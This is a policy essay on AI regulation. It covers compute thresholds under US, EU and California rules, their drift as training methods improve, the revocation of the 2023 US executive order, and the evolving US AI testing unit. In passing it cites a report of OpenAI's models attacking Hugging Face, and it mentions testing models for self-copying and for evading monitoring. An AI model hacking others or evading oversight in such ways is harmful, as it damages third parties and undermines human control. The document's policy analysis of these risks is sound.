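Governments that want to check dangerous AI models themselves, rather than trust a company's board, must first define which ones to check. Since 2023, American and European rules have mostly done this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Relying on a threshold means assuming that the models worth worrying about will be above it for as long as the rule lasts. In 2026, Anthropic released several of the world's most capable models, and most of that year's models were below the threshold in California's law.

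### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators would rather know how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test it before it exists. Its training compute is easy to estimate in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defence of the approach, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 10,000 chips would need a year to perform 10^26 operations. A company has to arrange for that many chips well before it starts, and the data centre's owner can confirm the total without learning how the model works. Developers also have a reason not to evade a threshold, because using less compute with the same methods usually produces a weaker model.

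Compute is only loosely connected to danger. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink predictably as its developer uses more compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they misbehave or someone misuses them. Heim and Koessler describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

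Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. In 2023 only a handful of developers could afford a training run near 10^26 operations, so regulators had few companies to watch. But AI chips are more widely spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell far enough, many other organisations would already have the chips to train one.

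### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about training plans, security for the model's weights and the results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
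| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, counting later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Its threshold for models trained on DNA or protein sequences was a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because these models are much smaller than chatbots and might help someone design a pathogen.

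Some laws rely on the compute threshold more than others. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough. California's SB 53 allows no such discretion. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside its definition of a frontier model, however capable the model is. Other states' laws may have the same weakness, because *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

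### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding better training methods, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute every year. If it takes T operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take T/g^t operations after t years.

From October 2023, when the White House issued its order, to December 2026 is about 3.1 years. If g is 3, the requirement falls by a factor of 3^3.1, or about 30, and capability that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023 now takes about 3 × 10^24. If g is 6, the factor is about 260 and the requirement is about 4 × 10^23. The 10,000 A100 chips that would have had to run for a year become about 340 chips in the first case and 40 in the second. (Real training runs get well below full speed, so all of these figures are too low by the same proportion.)

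| Annual gain (g) | Reduction over 3.1 years | Compute now equivalent to 10^26 in 2023 | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 times | 3 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 260 times | 4 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 | 5,400 times | 2 × 10^22 | 10 months |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which covered 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The paper therefore combines the results of many tests to put each model's capability and each test's difficulty on a single scale. Researchers can then compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level.

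The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI, which worked on it with Google DeepMind researchers, calls the method "just an early attempt". Such estimates also depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used. If those guesses were three times too high for the newest models and correct for the oldest, a sixfold rate measured over three years would correspond to a true rate of about 8.7-fold.

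*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the sixfold estimate, objects that a few models drive the result, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers apparently made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with much less. This objection seems right here, because the 2023 threshold was not based on a wasteful model. But even at the threefold rate, the lowest of the three, the threshold is off by a factor of 30.

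The formula also assumes that g is constant and the same for runs of every size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over its predecessor in larger runs. Gains measured in large runs may therefore overstate what a small developer can do with 4 × 10^23 operations.

However, g may be rising. The nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that AI was helping to improve itself, but it cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

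### Reasoning, distillation and compute at use

A regulator could keep up with better methods by lowering the threshold every year if those methods only reduced the compute needed for a given capability. Three other developments have weakened the connection between training compute and capability.

In reasoning training, a model that has finished pre-training practises solving problems and learns to work through them at length. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the compute used. They knew that these later stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In September 2024, a few months after their paper appeared, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

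In a 2025 article with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 percent. The additional training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. SB 53 counts this later training, but it gives an operation used to train reasoning the same weight as any other.

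OpenAI's own figures also support this. In November 2026 it published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly each predicts text before later training. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement over those years therefore came from later stages of training, except in the larger GPT-4.5.

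The second development is distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the compute. Most rules count only the student's own training compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and a student with 3 × 10^25, and millions of people use the student. Only the teacher crosses a threshold of 10^26, although the student may be nearly as capable. New York's legislators noticed this gap, and the version of the RAISE Act they passed also covered a student of a frontier model if training the student cost more than $5 million in compute.

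Companies can also use one model to write another's training text or grade its answers. The EU counts the compute used to write such text, while the US order did not.

Third, developers and users can use more compute when they run a model, by letting it think for longer or giving it tools such as a web browser or a place to write and test code. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes an ordinary Claude model much better at programming without further training. A threshold on training compute does not account for any of this, and designing one that did would be hard because customers often add the tools after the model's release.

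### Claude models below 10^26

The clearest evidence that the thresholds had become a poorer guide to risk came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's next sentence, "In many cases they used considerably less", and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes training after the first stage. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

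Outsiders had guessed higher. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov recalls estimating 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and now thinks Anthropic used about half as many chips as he had assumed. Only days before, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Not all of these figures conflict with Kaplan's, because he wrote "most", which Nesov points out leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

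Anthropic has an interest in the question. Sacks says the company wrote a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for a lower threshold. But METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, had already concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration.

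Most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, so California does not require Anthropic to publish a safety report before it releases them. Anthropic publishes reports on them anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods would not have to publish any for similar models, and if it never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the law would not apply to it at all.

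backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about proposed international agreements, many of which depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 operations, a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replies that this depends on where the serious danger begins. By his reckoning, a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the methods of 2026. If only models at that level are dangerous enough to matter, the old threshold is still roughly in the right place, though by luck. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when the White House chose the number, so nobody could have checked which capabilities it stood for.

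### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set in October 2023 would have had to rise about 74-fold over the following 3.1 years to keep covering only the leading models. It would have had to fall between 30-fold and 260-fold to keep covering the same capability. The drafters wanted both kinds of coverage, and one threshold could provide them in 2023 because the most capable models were also the largest.

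*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 percent intervals). It also expects the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. If public estimates of compute have been too high for other developers as well as Anthropic, the forecasts are probably too high as well. Epoch AI warns of an undercount in its own projections, because more of the models above a threshold go undocumented as it falls further behind the frontier. It concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

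Sacks makes this kind of objection to the draft federal bill. He argues that a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and favor large laboratories that can afford the paperwork. The cost to small companies is a fair concern, but Sacks compared the threshold with leading models that he believed took 100 times as much compute. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the gap is less than tenfold.

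### A first filter that nobody adjusted

Defenders of thresholds have a good answer to much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study. Test results, rather than compute, would then determine what safeguards a developer needed. They also wanted regulators to update the threshold. If the filter picks out a harmless model, testing can show that it is harmless, and the only loss is the time and money spent on the tests.

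This answer works much less well for models that the filter misses, because nobody then has a duty to test them. It also depends on the updates, and the record there is poor:

- The 2023 US order told the Commerce Department to define the threshold and revise it regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, and it had not finished the rule when the order ended.
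- The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept 10^25.
- SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to the text from the California Legislature.
- SB 53 originally let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, so that the law would keep up with technology, as an early committee analysis by the California State Assembly explains. Legislators removed that power, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists the removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

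SB 53 has California's technology department recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from January 2027, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. No regulator appears to have changed any of these compute thresholds since adopting them.

Industry opposition explains California's decision, and companies had a reasonable argument, since an official who can redefine a term can extend a law to businesses that never expected it. The other cases have more to do with the difficulty of knowing how to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler themselves acknowledged that it was not obvious which way a threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the models it covers are harmless is a reason to raise it. An official who can update the number but has no rule for doing so will find it easiest to leave it alone.

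### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. Capability tests capture the effects of reasoning training, distillation and tools, as long as testers get as much out of the model as its users will. But they give no warning before training, cost far more than counting operations, and often produce ambiguous results. They also need a trigger. An early draft of SB 1047 tried to combine the two approaches by covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. Critics objected that the draft did not specify which benchmarks, and legislators dropped the clause.

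In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on a different number, pre-training loss. No company would cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

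Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect anything done after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

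A threshold could also move with the frontier, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so the number of regulated models would stay steady. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. If it were 1.5 × 10^27, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10^26 and would miss most of the 2026 Claude models. A relative threshold also stops covering models once they fall far enough behind the largest run, even if they can still help someone make a weapon.

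Rules can instead apply to companies. SB 53 does this in part, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only if they also cross the compute threshold. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further. Its size tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a compute test of 10^26, which a commission could adjust. A law of this kind could cover all of a company's models, including distilled ones and those it uses only internally, and more efficient algorithms wouldn't bring a company below the staff threshold. But it could miss a small company with a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as the compute needed to build one falls.

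For the next few years, a rule attached to companies looks like the best main test, because the organisations with the most capable models are still very large. A low compute threshold could serve as a backup that requires smaller developers only to notify the regulator. That would address most of Sacks's complaint about cost. Neither test would fix badly written duties. For example, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident.

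### Warnings in print

The drift was public knowledge before any of these rules existed. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that matching the best image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less compute than it had seven years earlier. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described the effect on thresholds, partly in reply to a paper by Sara Hooker that warned thresholds might quickly become obsolete. They thought Hooker's paper lacked nuance and expected any change to be gradual. They were roughly right about algorithmic efficiency, but even gradual change is enough to make an unrevised threshold obsolete, and reasoning models arrived suddenly.

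California's legislators had the most warning. When they passed SB 53 in September 2025, o1 was a year old. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V3 model in December 2024, with enough technical detail for anyone to estimate its training compute. The usual rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold, yet V3 competed with the best American chatbots of the time. An assumption-based planner would have called this a signpost. The law's own findings, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose a catastrophic risk, and that "additional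 legislation may be needed at that time".

In assumption-based planning terms, they identified a vulnerable assumption and postponed the hedge. Postponing it is sensible only if there will be time to act after the warning. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), a panel that advised Newsom recommended in November 2026, among much else, that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but an ordinary bill that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. If g is 6, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen about another sevenfold by then.

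Regulators could do little to keep this assumption true, since they could hardly stop researchers from finding better methods. Hedging against its failure would have been simple. SB 53 could have divided its threshold by three every January unless a regulator decided otherwise. Starting from 10^26 in 2026, the threshold would have fallen to about 3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 10^25 in 2028. The law could also have let regulators designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the EU can. Both provisions would have faced the same opposition that removed the attorney general's power to update the law.

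## The assumption that a policy will outlast its authors: the 2023 US executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House. The order lasted less than 15 months, so its compute threshold had little time to go out of date. It required frontier developers to report regularly to the government on their most powerful models, but any new president could end that requirement.

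### What developers had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 placed a duty on private companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or could easily be modified to be good at them. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty applied to models above the order's compute threshold.

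A company developing such a model, or planning to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

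The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power.

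Section 4.2 did not give the government power to block a release. Before the guidance existed, a company that had not run any tests did not have to report any results.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the Commerce Department's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it thought were developing such models. The bureau then proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. Every quarter, companies would have to tell the bureau about any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. A company that stopped this work would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

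### A power borrowed from a 1950 defence law

To make private companies hand over information by executive order, a president has to cite a power that the Constitution or Congress has granted, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *The AI Executive Order*. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It also lets them collect information to study whether American industry can support the military.

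The bureau therefore had to present safety reporting as a study of the defence industry. It argued that makers of military equipment and security software would build on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and well protected. The bureau also wanted to know what an enemy could do with them. The argument is reasonable, but it justifies a safety rule indirectly. Morrison Foerster treated the president's authority as an open question.

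The act allows a president to collect this information but does not require it. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, presidents can amend, repeal or replace any executive order, including their predecessors', so policies made this way may be less likely to last.

### The revocation and what it left in place

Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, with a single line in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order was 59th on a list of 78 cancelled orders and memoranda. The introduction criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but gives no reason specific to AI.

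On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. It also called for a new action plan within 180 days. An advocate quoted in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) said agencies had already frozen their work.

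The reporting duty ended with the order, and the bureau never finished its rule. Public comment on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from mid-November.

Much of the rest was already complete. O'Brien and Parvini report that agencies had largely finished a "sprint" to study AI's effects on everything from cybersecurity to education. The developers' reporting duty was a major piece that remained. Defense One (2024) reports that by July 2024 the order had produced guidance on how agencies should use AI in high-risk settings and a final rule against discrimination in health programmes. The government also kept the answers to its January 2024 survey.

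Other policies survived for a while because they were in separate documents. The White House budget office had issued guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, and the replacement order gave the office 60 days to revise it. Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on AI data centres stayed in force until July, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

The Defense Production Act also remained available. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably meant the part of the act that lets the government force companies to accept contracts, a much stronger power than the one Biden used. Because Biden had already applied the act to AI, Anthropic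 would find it harder to argue that the act did not cover AI at all.

### Plans that relied on the order

Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that the order codified the voluntary White House commitments of July 2023, so developers had reason to expect lasting federal oversight. Morrison Foerster told its clients that the White House had said the mandate would be enforceable and would apply to all future commercial models in the United States. The law firm expected some companies to build models just below the threshold to avoid reporting.

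Developers could adapt easily when the reporting duty disappeared, because they only had to stop reporting, but it was worse for people who had hoped to build on the duty. In a response to the proposed rule, IAPS, a think tank, recommended also letting individual employees and outsiders send reports voluntarily. These reports could have revealed problems that a company preferred to hide, but the recommendation relied on a reporting system being in place. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed that the White House govern AI through existing powers, including the Defense Production Act, but this depended on having a president who wanted to use them.

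Biden's data centre order also cited Executive Order 14110 as a source of its priorities, but it remained in force for six months after the 2023 order was revoked. The data centre order therefore did not depend on the 2023 order's survival.

### Burden or minimal duty

*President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet from the new administration, said that Biden's order had created "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological lead. In December 2025, Trump called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Investors had made similar complaints during the campaign. Fortune (2024) quoted Marc Andreessen's worry that the United States would "hamstring" itself while China pressed ahead.

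The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau had a motive to make its estimate low, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need only about two full-time employees. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order would lead to complex new burdens on small businesses, but that is a poor description of the reporting duty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, objected to the quarterly schedule but recommended annual reports, which suggests that it could accept some reporting.

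The critics had a better argument about how Biden made the policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the White House should not make AI law "by executive decree", as quoted in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. The National Taxpayers Union called this use of the Defense Production Act an overreach. A company could reasonably fear that the duty would grow, since the order let officials change the threshold and the proposed rule let the bureau ask about more topics.

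Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". TIME also reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to build extremely powerful systems first. The question was very general, though, and people who favour caution might still have disliked this order.

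The law required the government to keep companies' reports confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the reports were. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the reporting duty put little burden on companies than that it made anyone safer.

### What assumption-based planning would have flagged

Some parts of the order depended much more than others on its staying in force. Agencies had between 30 and 365 days to carry out most of their tasks, and the law firm Akin Gump noted in 2023 that the last deadlines fell just before the 2024 election. Whether or not Biden's staff intended this, the schedule allowed agencies to finish their studies and guidance even if he lost. The reporting duty had no end date, so it would continue only if the order stayed in force.

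The order was also plainly vulnerable, because a presidential election was a year away and a court could have ruled that the Defense Production Act did not give the president this authority. Congress also has to keep renewing the act.

There were clear signposts that the order might be revoked. About a month after Biden signed it, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order", as the Washington Examiner reported. Politicians make many promises at rallies, so by itself this was weak evidence. The evidence became much stronger in July 2024, when the Republican Party put the pledge in its platform, and Trump's victory in November left little doubt. Anyone relying on the order had more than a year's notice from the first signpost and six months from the second before Trump kept his promise and their assumption failed.

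A law would have been the most durable protection. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME that federal legislation "would bring a lot more stability to AI policy". Members of Congress had introduced more than 80 bills related to AI, but according to TIME, none was likely to pass soon. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so a bill to preserve the reporting duty would have needed votes from a party that had promised to repeal the order.

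The bureau did try to write a permanent rule, but it started late. It published its proposal more than ten months after Biden signed the order and two months after the Republican platform appeared. The comment period closed only 101 days before the inauguration. A proposal in the spring of 2024 would have had a much better chance of becoming final in time.

A finished reporting rule would have been somewhat harder to remove. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating the president's powers under it, as well as Biden's AI order, so a final version might have survived the revocation. But the bureau's treatment of another rule suggests that it would probably have lasted only some months longer than the order, unless the new administration decided that it wanted the information. Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced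 AI chips, on 15 January 2025. In May, before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule. Formally rescinding it required another regulation, but the bureau told its staff to stop enforcing the rule in the meantime.

Written agreements with developers were the easiest hedge against repeal, and the government already had some. TIME pointed out in 2024 that most leading companies had agreed at the Seoul summit to share safety information with governments, so a repeal might not have an immediate effect on national security. The US AI Safety Institute also had access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such agreements did not need Congress, and they suited an administration opposed to mandatory rules. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models relied on voluntary cooperation and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the National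 Law Review. But a developer can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, or can sign and then publish its safety report late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Biden's staff may therefore have had no better instrument than the order. They could not pass a law without Congress, the next president could abandon a rule, and an agreement could not bind an unwilling company. The order at least produced one round of mandatory reports and a year of work by agencies. Biden could still have signed it under ABP, but his administration would have treated the reporting duty as temporary from December 2023, proposed the rule earlier and sought agreements with more developers before the election.

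People outside the government could also have taken their proposals to the states. By 2024 California legislators were already using the order's compute threshold in SB 1047, as Harned noted in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. An employee reporting channel like the one IAPS wanted could have gone into a state bill, where it would not have depended on who won the presidency.

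## The assumption that a public testing body will keep its role: the US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had the access agreements that might have softened the effect of the repeal of Biden's order. Trump did not close the unit when he revoked the order in January 2025. Since then it has been renamed twice and has lost three directors, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has taken over a central decision in the government's testing of new models. The unit still tests models and writes guidance, but it publishes much less about what it finds.

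### What the institute was for

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, within days of the executive order, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. The institute's job was to develop tests for dangerous abilities in advanced models, run some of the tests itself and write guidance for developers. By January 2025 it had produced a second draft of advice on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse powerful models, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). It also had a consortium with more than 280 member organisations, according to the wiki EA Crux Project.

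Congress had not passed a law creating the institute or defining its duties, so a Commerce Secretary could change its name and mission without a vote. Companies also did not have to give it access to their models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to provide major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

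After those reports, it was reasonable to build safety plans around the institute. Such plans assumed that a public body with technical expertise would test models before release, publish the results, reach its conclusions independently of companies and politicians, and develop standards for everyone else. Because the government accepted voluntary promises from developers, it needed someone else to check what they reported.

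Plans continued to rely on the unit. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law that would give the unit more resources and responsibilities. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that OpenAI had presented its proposals as a list of duties when they were "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". It said the central proposals, such as evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, could not work until other things were in place.

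### A new name and mission in 2025

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

Under its current mission, described on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit is the industry's main contact in the government for testing. It is supposed to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

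The focus on demonstrable risks is defensible, since a small staff has to choose and these risks are among the easier ones to measure. The last task, helping American companies resist foreign rules, fits less well, because the same few people also have to look for faults in American models, and some of those rules exist because of such faults.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the new focus, but its president, Brad Carson, warned that lawmakers now had to make sure the unit had "sufficient resources and authority".

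### Mythos and the return of pre-release testing

The Trump administration opposed checks on new models when it took office. It returned to pre-release testing in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. By 5 May, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI was the obvious body to do the work, because it already had the testers and the agreements with developers.

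In April the White House also removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took on the job as well.

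On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and officials did not explain why. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they finished an executive order on the same subject. The deletion therefore doesn't show that the companies had withdrawn.

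### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy that he feared could dull America's technological edge, as Newsday reported. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes professional firms' articles, explains the process that the order set up:

1. A developer may submit a new model to the government for evaluation.
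2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the NSA's director decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

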